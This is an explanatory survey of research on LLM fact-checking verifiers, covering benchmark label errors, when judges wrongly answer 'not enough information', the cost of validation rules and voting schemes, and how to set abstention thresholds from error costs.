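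Claims were often ambiguous because of the kind of detail that makes a verifier over-strict. For one claim, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" both referred to the football club Manchester United. In other cases, the document contained incomplete information or a slightly different number, such as 1000.3 instead of the 1000 in the claim.

How strictly a model treats such claims depends on the model and its prompt. Of 60 ambiguous claims whose main difficulty was incomplete or indirect information in the document, GPT-4o labelled 50 supported and Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 35. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt lowered these numbers to 40 and 24. The examples also raised GPT-4o's score on the unambiguous claims from 83.3 to 87.3, so a model can become both stricter and more accurate.

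In 32 of the 68 model errors, the model overlooked a detail of the claim. This is nearly the opposite of the main fault in Peerify, where models had the right passage but required a detail that the passage didn't repeat.

Wrong and ambiguous labels can also change which verifier appears best. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, rose only from 73.4 to 81.2 and fell from second place to fifth. Part of this change may come from how claims were selected for review. People reviewed only claims on which one of four general-purpose models disagreed with the label, so the corrections probably favour models that reason like those four. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking, but o1 may resemble them more than MiniCheck does.

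About 16% of the claims had wrong or ambiguous labels, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying this rate to the original datasets. They had already filtered out many unclear claims and balanced the number of supported and unsupported ones. The reviewers also saw a model's explanation before deciding, which could have influenced them. In the first round, they agreed with each other on only 52.4% of the claims.

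### Evidence for claims labelled "not enough information"

An agent that finds evidence for a claim whose reference label is Unknown appears to have made a mistake. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in FEVER, a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia. The program it describes first consults DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, then searches the web if necessary. The researchers selected 150 claims that FEVER labels NotEnoughInfo but for which the program had consistently found evidence. Two people then judged whether the evidence was sufficient for the program's verdict.

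At least one of the two annotators considered the evidence sufficient for more than 70% of the claims. This is a lenient measure, because it requires only one person's approval. The annotators gave the same answer for 70.7% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.385 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These figures imply that both annotators accepted the evidence for about 69 claims, a little under half, while only one accepted it for 44 and neither did for 37.

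The result doesn't apply to all of FEVER's NotEnoughInfo claims, because Kolli and colleagues chose only claims for which their program had found something. Their prompt for the web search also required the model to answer Supported or Refuted, even when the evidence was weak.

FEVER's annotators judged claims against Wikipedia, and a later web search can find evidence that Wikipedia lacked. Finding such evidence doesn't show that the annotators were careless, but it makes their labels unreliable for scoring an agent that searches the web. The agent loses a point if it finds good evidence and answers true, and gains one if it finds the same evidence but answers Unknown out of excessive caution.

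### When people accept too much

People can also be too lenient. *DeepFact* recruited PhD students who had each published at least one first-author paper in their field. The students proposed research questions and checked claims in AI-written reports that answered them. Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, of which 23 were supported and 120 had been altered to introduce an error.

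Working alone, the participants judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The participants made 56 errors and gave 87 correct answers. Only 23 of the claims were supported, so at most 23 of the errors were false rejections and at least 33 were false acceptances.

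The researchers then showed the participants verdicts and explanations from three successive agents. They told the participants that the agents might be wrong and let them keep or change their answers. The participants' accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first agent, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. In the first round, they corrected their answers to 22.4% of the hidden claims and changed a right answer to a wrong one for 2.8%.

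The 60.8% does not estimate how often specialists are wrong about ordinary claims, because the researchers designed most of the hidden claims to contain realistic but subtle errors. Only 27% of the other claims in the test were unsupported. Still, the experiment shows that qualified people can mislabel a claim because they miss an error. A verifier that correctly rejects the claim will then appear too strict. This could also have happened in Wang and colleagues' study, where the experts had accepted all five of the published claims that the agent did not accept.

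An earlier study had already shown that human labels could be less accurate than a verifier's. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, tested SAFE, a program that splits a text into single facts and checks each with Google searches. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers re-examined 100 disagreements, they found SAFE right in 76. But they did not re-examine the facts SAFE and the annotators agreed on, so errors both had made remained in the results.

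SAFE did much worse on the technical claims in *DeepFact*. Measured against the revised labels, it accepted only 40.6% of the supported claims, compared with 88.2% for *DeepFact*'s agent. When SAFE accepted a claim, it was right 76.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for *DeepFact*'s agent.

Over-strict judging is only one possible reason for SAFE's low recall. SAFE reads short search excerpts, while *DeepFact*'s agent retrieves whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. The researchers also counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any one of the facts in it, so one failed search could cause a correct sentence to be counted as unsupported. The comparison may also favour *DeepFact*'s agent, because the participants had revised the labels after seeing verdicts from two versions of it.

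### How label errors create and hide over-strictness

Errors in the reference labels can make the same verifier look too strict or too lenient. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 claims are truly supported and 400 are not. A verifier wrongly rejects 60 of the supported claims, a false rejection rate of 10%, and wrongly accepts 40 of the unsupported ones, also 10%.

Suppose that lenient annotators label 40 of the unsupported claims as supported. The verifier correctly rejects 36 of these, but each counts as a false rejection. Strict annotators instead label 60 of the supported claims as unsupported. If they misjudge the same details as the verifier, the verifier might reject 30 of those claims too, and these false rejections count as correct.

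| Reference labels | Claims labelled supported | Rejected by the verifier | Apparent false rejection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 600 | 60 | 10.0% |
| Too lenient | 640 | 96 | 15.0% |
| Too strict, with shared errors | 540 | 30 | 5.6% |

The strict labels hide the verifier's over-strictness only because the annotators and the verifier share so many errors. If their errors were independent, the verifier would reject about six of the 60 mislabelled claims, and the apparent rate would stay at 10%. But shared errors are plausible, because an annotator and a model may both label a claim Unknown when a passage uses a different name for the same team, or when they miss evidence spread across a document.

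An audit of only the disagreements would find the 36 correct rejections counted as errors but miss the 30 over-strict verdicts counted as correct, because the verifier and the label agree on those. *DeepFact* audited only its agent's disagreements with the labels in two older datasets. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the agent disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. The audit attributed about 19 of these disagreements to problems such as ambiguous claims and labels that didn't match the evidence, which raised the agent's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. On Factcheck-Bench, the estimate rose from 82.0% to 93.0%.

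A label can also be accurate but record something other than whether the evidence supports the claim. In addition to the claims from papers, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues collected 800 claims from real peer reviews and labelled them in two ways. One set of labels records whether the paper's authors agreed with the reviewer in their reply, and the other records whether the paper itself supports the claim. Two language models proposed each label, and a person decided when the models disagreed.

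The two sets of labels match for only 175 claims, or 21.9%. Chance would produce a match for about 20%, given how often each set uses each label. Based on the paper, 359 claims are labelled Not Determined, compared with only 84 based on the authors' replies. A verifier that reads the paper and correctly answers Not Determined will therefore often look over-strict when scored against the authors' replies.

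Claims with known answers avoid many of these problems, provided that the set includes both supported and unsupported claims. For other claims, reviewers need to read the cases where the verifier and the label disagree and a random sample of those where they agree. They should also judge the evidence before they see either verdict, so that a persuasive explanation doesn't influence them.

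## Experiments that keep the evidence fixed

When an agent answers Unknown to a true claim, either its search or its judgement may have failed, and comparing whole agents can't show which. If an agent answers Unknown less often after its developers install a new model, the new model may judge more leniently, or it may write better queries and find better pages. Researchers can rule out better searching by giving both models the same passages.

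Giving judges identical passages shows which one abstains more often. To tell whether an abstention is wrong, researchers also need to know that the passages settle the claim. They usually check whether the judge received all the evidence that human annotators relied on for the reference label. If it did, a failed search cannot explain the verdict, though the annotators may have made mistakes.

### Thirty-three abstentions with the evidence in hand

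Pavlíček and colleagues tested 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. The judge was Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters.

The search ran on tiny collections built from the annotators' own evidence, so that it would almost never fail. The FEVER collection had only 46 passages. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own collection, containing only the questions and answers that annotators had written about it. A single search then gave the judge the complete annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

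The system still got 78 claims wrong. For 34 of them, the reference label was supported or refuted but the final verdict was "not enough information" (NEI). The judge had the complete annotated evidence for 33 of these 34. More elaborate search procedures used two to nine times as many model calls without improving accuracy, because the system had already found almost all the evidence.

In 15 of the 33 cases, the judge itself answered NEI. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which a validation rule changed to NEI.

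Of the 33 claims that the system labelled NEI despite complete evidence, seven were true and 26 were false according to their reference labels. These made up 8% of the 84 supported claims and 20% of the 131 refuted ones. Most of the errors were failures to label false claims as refuted, which is a different problem from rejecting true claims. The judge abstained on three of the seven true claims, and the rules imposed NEI on the other four, two of which the judge had correctly labelled as supported.

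### What the validation rules cost

Each rule can only change a verdict to NEI. A change is beneficial if NEI was the right label, harmful if it removes a correct verdict, and neutral if it replaces one wrong verdict with another.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A passage must point the same way as the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Passages must establish who said what, and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
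| A verdict of conflict needs passages on both sides, and vice versa | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| The evidence must cover the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All rules | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66. With the rules, the number of correct verdicts rose by one on FEVER and did not change on FEVER 2.0.

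Random variation between runs does not explain the loss on AVeriTeC. That variation was considerable, since sending the judge identical requests a second time changed 20 of its 293 verdicts, but the counts of 71 and 65 come from the same replies, before and after the rules were applied. The rules also reduced the number of correct AVeriTeC verdicts by six to nine in each of 13 search set-ups.

Most of the harm came from the rule that checks who said what. A program applies this rule whenever it finds a reporting word such as "said" or "declared" in the claim. The judge correctly refuted a claim that Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case "had been declared" by 11 March 2020, using a passage that reported no confirmed cases on that date. But the word "declared" triggered the check, which blocked the verdict even though the claim wasn't about anyone's statement. In a claim about how much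 of Nigeria's revenue "goes to states", the program treated "states" as a reporting verb.

The rule about matching passages rejected two true claims that each needed a pair of passages. The judge had marked each passage as partial support and correctly concluded that together they supported the claim. But the rule demanded a single complete source, so when the program found no passage that supported the whole claim, it changed the verdict to NEI.

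The same rule also caught five real contradictions between the judge's reasoning and its verdict. In one, a FEVER claim said that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions, and the judge had a passage saying that the holiday honours them. The judge concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as the verdict. The rule changed all five verdicts to NEI. All five would have been correct if the program had instead taken the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages.

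Pavlíček and colleagues recommend recording accuracy before and after the rules run, rather than removing the rules, because readers have little use for a verdict that nobody can trace to a passage. Their measurements are limited because they had used all 293 claims while developing the system, and because AVeriTeC annotators' answers are easier to read than web pages. When they replaced those answers with archived web pages, the rules made 14 harmful changes and only one beneficial change on AVeriTeC.

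Requiring two verifiers to agree can have a similar drawback. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) covers 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. For each claim, a language model and a smaller program trained to recognise entailment received the same five sentences. If they disagreed, the verdict became "not enough evidence".

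This rule lowered the F1 score, averaged over the three labels, for every language model tested. The score fell from 0.794 to 0.739 for Qwen3 8B, from 0.720 to 0.673 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.639 to 0.599 for Mistral 7B. The entailment program scored only 0.316 by itself. It also chose support or contradiction unless its scores for the two were almost equal, so it could rarely abstain correctly. Giving such a weak program a veto was likely to lower the F1 score, and a better second verifier might lower it less.

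### The inferences that the judge refused

The 15 abstentions by the judge itself fall into four groups:

- In five, the evidence gave a property that seemed incompatible with the claim. A passage called *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film, and the judge did not accept this as refuting the claim that it was a horror film.
- In two, the judge did not accept "started living" as meaning "was born".
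- In four, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news story. The judge objected that the passages did not address the event itself.
- In four, the judge did not take a step of arithmetic or evaluation, such as dividing one stated count by another to check a percentage, or deciding whether a set of rules was "very strict".

The refusal to divide is the hardest to defend, because the percentage follows from the two counts. The claim was true, so this was a clear false rejection. The verdicts in the satire cases also look too strict, because an invented story is good reason to think the event never happened, and a human fact-checker would normally treat it that way.

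The film is a closer case because a film can be both science fiction and horror. FEVER's guidelines warned annotators against this kind of inference in the example about Shakira's citizenship. Under those guidelines, the judge's answer was reasonable and the label may be wrong.

Pavlíček and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to propose these groups, and no independent human reader validated them. The split between 15 abstentions by the judge and 18 by the rules comes directly from the saved replies and doesn't depend on Claude. Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that a prompt could specify which inferences the judge may make, but they did not test such a prompt.

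### Ten judges with the same passages

To see whether other models behave the same way, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten open models identical passages for the same 293 claims. The table shows how many of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted the models judged NEI.

| Judge | Ended as NEI | Imposed by a rule | Net effect of the rules on correct verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 17 | 10 | +4 |
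| Qwen 3.5 122B | 28 | 8 | −3 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 37 | 10 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 40 | 8 | −5 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 43 | 4 | −2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44 | 9 | −7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50 | 7 | −6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 60 | 5 | +3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 75 | 21 | −15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 82 | 3 | 0 |

The share ranges from 8% to 38%, and differences in the evidence can't explain this variation. For nine of the ten models, most of the abstentions came from the judge rather than a rule. The smallest Qwen model abstained least.

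The effect of the rules also depended on the model. Muse Glimmer often answered "supported" while reporting that the evidence covered too little of the claim, and the coverage rule overturned 15 of its verdicts. That rule had changed nothing in the main experiment with Qwen 3.5 9B. The system did not yet include the rule about reporting words, which helps explain why the rules gave Qwen 3.5 9B four more correct verdicts here.

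These figures don't show how many abstentions were mistakes, because Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages included the complete annotated evidence. At least seven of the ten judges abstained on the same 26 claims. The passages for those claims may have been insufficient, or the models may share the same strict standard.

### When the judge could search all of Wikipedia

The tiny collections made some NEI claims too easy. For 39 of the 65 NEI claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, the collection contained nothing on the subject, and the system got 38 of them right. For the other 26, the collection contained passages about a related claim, and the system got only 11 right.

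*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) distinguishes cases where every passage is about something else from cases where a passage covers the right subject but leaves the claim open. Answering NEI is easy in the first case and much harder in the second.

Pavlíček and colleagues then let the system search a complete copy of Wikipedia, with 20.8 million passages. Correct NEI verdicts fell from 24 to 6 out of 34 on FEVER, and from 25 to 8 out of 31 on FEVER 2.0. Of the 51 NEI claims the system got wrong with this larger collection, it labelled 48 as supported or refuted, and three were technical failures. On claims that did have evidence, the number of correct verdicts changed by only one in each dataset.

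The same judge that did not infer a film's genre therefore readily gave verdicts on claims that the annotators had left open. However, nobody checked whether these verdicts were justified. Kolli and colleagues' annotators had found good evidence for some FEVER claims with this label, so a few of the apparent errors may be labelling errors.

On AVeriTeC, accuracy fell from 65% to 36% when the system had to search archived web pages. Only six claims reached the judge with every page the annotators had cited, so the errors in that setting are weak evidence of how strict the judge was.

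### A larger judge that abstained more

The same group's *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tests whether a larger model judges claims better when it cannot search for evidence. For each of 300 other AVeriTeC claims, the judge received the annotators' answers mixed with answers written for different claims, usually eight passages in all. The table shows the number of correct verdicts by reference label. The last two rows are for procedures that use the 9B model several times.

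| Judge or procedure | Supported (105) | Refuted (105) | NEI (45) | Conflicting (45) | All (300) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 | 186 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 | 156 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 | 157 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 | 99 |
| Vote of five (9B) | 74 | 83 | 33 | 6 | 196 |
| Tribunal (9B) | 69 | 61 | 34 | 0 | 164 |

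The 27B model answered NEI 151 times, compared with 93 for the 9B model. When it gave another label, it was right slightly more often, 81% of the time compared with 75%. Its lower total comes almost entirely from supported claims, where its recall was 42%, compared with 69% for the smaller model. The two models were level on refuted claims.

The prompt probably contributed to this pattern. It allows a verdict of supported only if the passages establish the "WHOLE claim", but it allows refuted if they contradict any important part. A model that follows these instructions more literally will return fewer supported verdicts without returning fewer refuted ones.

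One claim named two men and said they had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The annotated evidence described the crime and the sentence but called the men only "the pair". The 9B model accepted the claim and described the missing names as a minor gap. The 27B model answered NEI because "none of the provided passages mention the specific names". The reference label was supported, so the 27B model's answer counted as an error.

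The larger model's cautious answer is defensible, since naming the wrong people as criminals would be a serious mistake. It also identified exactly what information was missing. An agent with a search tool could have looked for the names, but the experiment did not allow searches.

The result doesn't show that larger models are stricter in general. The researchers had developed the prompt with the 9B model and did not try one adapted to the larger model. They also compressed all the models to run on one machine and switched off their step-by-step reasoning. The comparison of ten judges used an earlier version of the same prompt, so it may have favoured the 9B model too.

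### Voting and dividing the work

Taking the majority verdict from five runs, with the passages in a different order each time, raised the 9B model's total of correct verdicts from 186 to 196. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.3 to 6.7 percentage points. Most of the improvement was on refuted claims. Correct verdicts on supported claims rose only from 72 to 74, so voting did little to reduce false rejections.

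In the Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger each propose quotations that support or refute the claim. A program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without knowing what its proposer intended it to show. The program accepts a quotation only if the auditor and the proposer agree on what it shows and no other rule blocks it. If the program accepts none, the Tribunal abstains.

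With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal decided 166 claims and got 78% of them right. It abstained on 132, including 63 that the single 9B judge had labelled correctly. Its rules also made a verdict of conflicting evidence almost impossible, so it missed most of the 45 claims with that label.

Some of the abstentions came from a rule about numbers. One claim was that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave shares of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In one version of the Tribunal, the proposers and the auditor all read this as a refutation, but the Tribunal abstained because its program required the claim to state the period of the comparison, and the claim didn't. The five other versions, which used different combinations of models, also abstained. Three of the single judges correctly refuted the claim.

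The auditor largely determined how strict the Tribunal was. Replacing only the 9B auditor with the 27B model reduced the supporting findings the program accepted from 106 to 68. Correct verdicts on supported claims fell from 69 to 47. Changing the models that proposed the quotations made much less difference.

The Tribunal worked better as a second opinion. When its verdicts overrode the 9B judge's except where it abstained, the total was 195, about the same as the vote of five, and the compute used was similar. The Tribunal corrected 16 of the judge's verdicts and changed seven from right to wrong.

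### When the evidence was missing

The researchers also removed the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims. A judge that relies on the evidence should then almost always answer NEI. The 9B model still gave a decided verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B model on 21. The Tribunal decided 38 with a 9B auditor and 25 with a 27B one.

One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated story mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted it accurately but treated it as a refutation, the 9B auditor agreed, and the Tribunal labelled the claim refuted.

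Between 63% and 81% of the decided verdicts matched the reference label, depending on the procedure, so some passages may have been relevant by chance or the models may have relied on memory. The 27B model's caution roughly halved the number of decisions made without the annotated evidence, but when that evidence was present, the same caution led it to miss 28 correct verdicts on supported claims.

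Training a model to abstain can produce a similar trade-off. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of when models decline to answer questions, several models trained this way abstained correctly more often, but only by attempting fewer questions. Answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for one model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for a larger one.

### A moderator that preferred neutral verdicts

Training can also make a judge less likely to choose a neutral label, as it did for the debate moderator in *Debating Truth*. The July 2025 version of the paper measures how often the moderator wrongly chose each neutral label on 500 AVeriTeC claims, using Llama 3.1 8B and evidence from a search. These figures differ from those quoted earlier.

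| Procedure | Wrongly "not enough evidence" | Wrongly "conflicting evidence" | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One model, no debate | 4.5% | 12.6% | 45.6% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 9.4% | 26.2% | 53.4% |
| Debate, trained moderator | 2.0% | 1.5% | 72.0% |

Debate roughly doubled both rates of wrongly neutral verdicts, although it also raised accuracy. Training then nearly eliminated these errors. But a single model trained on the same dataset reached 70.2% accuracy without debate, so most of the final accuracy probably comes from training.

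The trained moderator may also have learned that neutral labels are rare in AVeriTeC, where about three claims in five are refuted. Without any evidence, it scored 65.0%, compared with 46.0% for the untrained moderator. Some of the increase in definite verdicts therefore did not come from reading the evidence better. On a set of claims where evidence is more often insufficient, the same training could make the moderator accept claims that the evidence doesn't support.

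### Sufficient context and proprietary models

Experiments on question answering suggest that the relation between size and abstention can be reversed. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the supplied passages contained enough information for a definite answer. The answer had to be plausible given the passages, but not necessarily correct. They did the sorting with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

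The larger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) usually answered correctly when the passages were sufficient. When the passages were insufficient, these models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models, such as Mistral 3 and Gemma 2, often abstained or made mistakes even with sufficient passages.

Supplying passages also made the larger models abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any passages at all may make a model more confident.

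The models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient, partly from memory and partly by guessing. Forcing them to abstain in every such case would discard those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, which raised by 2% to 10% the share of given answers that were correct.

Question answering differs from claim checking because the model has to produce an answer instead of assessing one that someone else has written. This may be one reason these results and those of Pavlíček and colleagues point in opposite directions. The models and prompts also differed.

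Model size doesn't reliably predict abstention in question answering either. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, measured how often models abstained when they had enough information to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a large proprietary model, abstained in 25.9% of these cases, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in 21.3%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, abstained in 12.0%.

Proprietary models can also abstain too rarely. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested leading open and proprietary models on reasoning questions that left out necessary information. The models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of these questions, and sometimes gave a definite answer after detecting that information was missing.

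Ghafoor and colleagues' experiment on false health claims used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the most recent proprietary models tested with fixed evidence. With the detailed prompt, Claude gave each claim the same verdict in all three runs, so taking a vote across runs would not have corrected its errors.

That experiment included no true claims, so the closest test of false rejections is Peerify's, which gave three smaller proprietary models the exact paragraph behind each true claim. Nobody has yet traced a leading proprietary model's abstentions the way Pavlíček and colleagues traced a 9B model's.

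## Choosing a threshold: false rejections against false acceptances

Two judges can read the same passages, agree that a claim is 80% likely to be true and still give different verdicts, because one requires 75% and the other 90%. Whether the second judge is too strict depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict.

### A rule for when to answer

Suppose that a correct verdict earns 1 point, Unknown earns nothing and a wrong verdict costs *c* points. If a verdict has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points on average. This is better than the zero for Unknown when *p*(1 + *c*) is greater than *c*, so the agent should answer only if

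*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

| Cost of a wrong verdict (*c*) | Answer only above | Average score for answering at *p* = 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

Someone who wants a rough idea of what a triage system costs might set *c* at 1, while someone deciding whether to rely on a symptom checker to find people with life-threatening conditions might set it at 9. An agent that is 80% sure of each triage claim should then accept the one about prices and label the other Unknown.

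Under this rule, an Unknown verdict is too strict if, given the evidence, the probability that a true or false verdict is right exceeds the threshold. An agent that abstains when it is 95% sure is acting as if the penalty for a wrong verdict were at least 19 points. Wang and colleagues did not specify a penalty in their agent's instructions, so the agent could not work out how much evidence was "sufficient".

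Chow published the rule in 1970 for classifiers that may refuse to decide. In his version, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and a fixed amount in between for a refusal. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a refusal penalty of 0.2. The classifier answers "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" if that probability is below 0.2, and otherwise refuses. Chow's refusal penalty equals 1/(1 + *c*), so 0.2 corresponds to a *c* of 4.

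Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to tests of language models. Most of the popular tests they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model then has nothing to lose by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, as some national exams do. (Their paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

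Fact-checking often needs a different penalty for each kind of error. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) points out that refusing a supported claim leads to a retry, a check by a stronger system or a caveat shown to the user, while accepting an unsupported one presents a falsehood as verified. If wrongly answering true loses 9 points and wrongly answering false loses 1, the agent should answer true when the claim's probability is above 0.9, false when it is below 0.5, and Unknown in between. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes ways to choose such a pair of thresholds from a program's measured error rates.

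Abstaining is only worthwhile if it prevents enough errors. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested an agent on 95 claims and allowed it to answer "uncertain". The reported percentages imply that it got 87 right and two wrong and abstained on six, three of which were true. The same model, GPT-5.4, got 93 right and two wrong when it used web search and couldn't abstain. The second system therefore scores six points more for any value of *c*. The abstentions, which Yang describes as a cautious response to weak sources, didn't lower the number of wrong verdicts. However, the two systems used different search tools, and 95 claims are too few to detect a small benefit.

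### When the stated probabilities are wrong

A threshold works only if the verifier is roughly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is correct. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with a probability of 0.8 should be right.

Underconfidence produces over-strict verdicts even with a sensible threshold. Suppose *c* is 3, which makes the threshold 0.75. An underconfident agent gives 100 verdicts a probability of 0.7, although 90 are right. It returns Unknown every time and scores 0, but giving its verdicts would have scored 90 − 3 × 10 = 60. An overconfident agent gives 100 verdicts a probability of 0.9, although only 60 are right. It gives every verdict and scores 60 − 3 × 40 = −60.

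Chow assumed the probabilities were known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later researchers showed that his rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors. But the estimates only need to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as long as the estimate is above 0.8.

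Writing a threshold in the prompt may not work, although it is the easiest way to set one. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 500 short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point instead of raising it. In a separate test, the threshold barely affected the models' responses even when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was correct.

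Larger models may do better. Moon also describes a test in which four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than if they had abstained every time.

The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon used labelled examples to adjust each model's estimate of the probability that its answer was correct, so that it matched the observed frequency of correct answers. A program then compared the adjusted estimate with the threshold. This worked as intended on questions like those used for the adjustment. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the models answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were correct. But when the models were tested on a harder collection of questions than the one used for the adjustment, their scores at 0.75 were worse than if they had always abstained,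 as they were without any adjustment.

These were questions to answer, whereas *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) applies thresholds to fact-checking. The system searches Wikipedia, generates 16 candidate verdicts with a small language model and scores each with an entailment program. A statistical model trained on 10,000 labelled claims then uses that score and other information, such as how many candidates agree, to estimate the probability that the verdict is correct. The verdict becomes Uncertain if that probability is below 0.60 or the entailment score is below 0.55.

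A threshold of 0.60 fits a *c* of 1.5. But the second threshold can also block a verdict that passes the first, so the whole system is stricter than that value suggests. Dixit and Pandey don't report measured results for other thresholds.

In their results, removing the calibration step lowered accuracy on FEVER from 84.7% to 77.5%. It also nearly doubled the Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome), from 0.083 to 0.161. The system uses the same probability to choose among the 16 candidates, so some of the benefit may come from choosing a better candidate rather than from abstaining at better times.

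Dixit and Pandey then labelled 250 of the system's errors by hand. Most were supported or refuted claims that the system had labelled Uncertain. Failed searches were the most common cause, followed by problems with calibration or the abstention thresholds. One type in the second group, "underconfident_correct", covers cases where the system had the right answer but gave it too little confidence or abstained. A lower threshold could recover some of these, but not the failed searches. In those, the system often retrieved a page about a different person or thing with a similar name. Those errors had the highest confidence, so raising the threshold wouldn't have stopped many of them either.

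### Five verifiers with different cut-offs

A verifier that returns only a label still has a threshold, because its training and prompt determine how much support a claim needs. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared five verifiers with human labels on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact. The verifiers included AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check attribution; DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment program; the OpenScholar judge, from a system that writes literature reviews; and RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating AI answers.

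The last three columns show the scores for these results. A verifier earns 1 point for each supported claim it accepts, loses *c* points for each unsupported claim it accepts, and gets no points for claims it doesn't accept. The reported rates imply 137 supported pairs and 71 unsupported ones.

| Verifier | Recall | Specificity | Score, *c* = 1 | Score, *c* = 3 | Score, *c* = 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
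| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 90 | 24 | −174 |
| OpenScholar judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62 | 50 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 57 | 45 | 9 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 38 | 32 | 14 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 32 | 28 | 16 |

A different verifier scores highest at each penalty for a false acceptance. AttrScore-3B is clearly the best when the two errors matter about equally and clearly the worst when the penalty is nine points (*c* = 9). The other four score too close together at that penalty to be ranked on 208 pairs.

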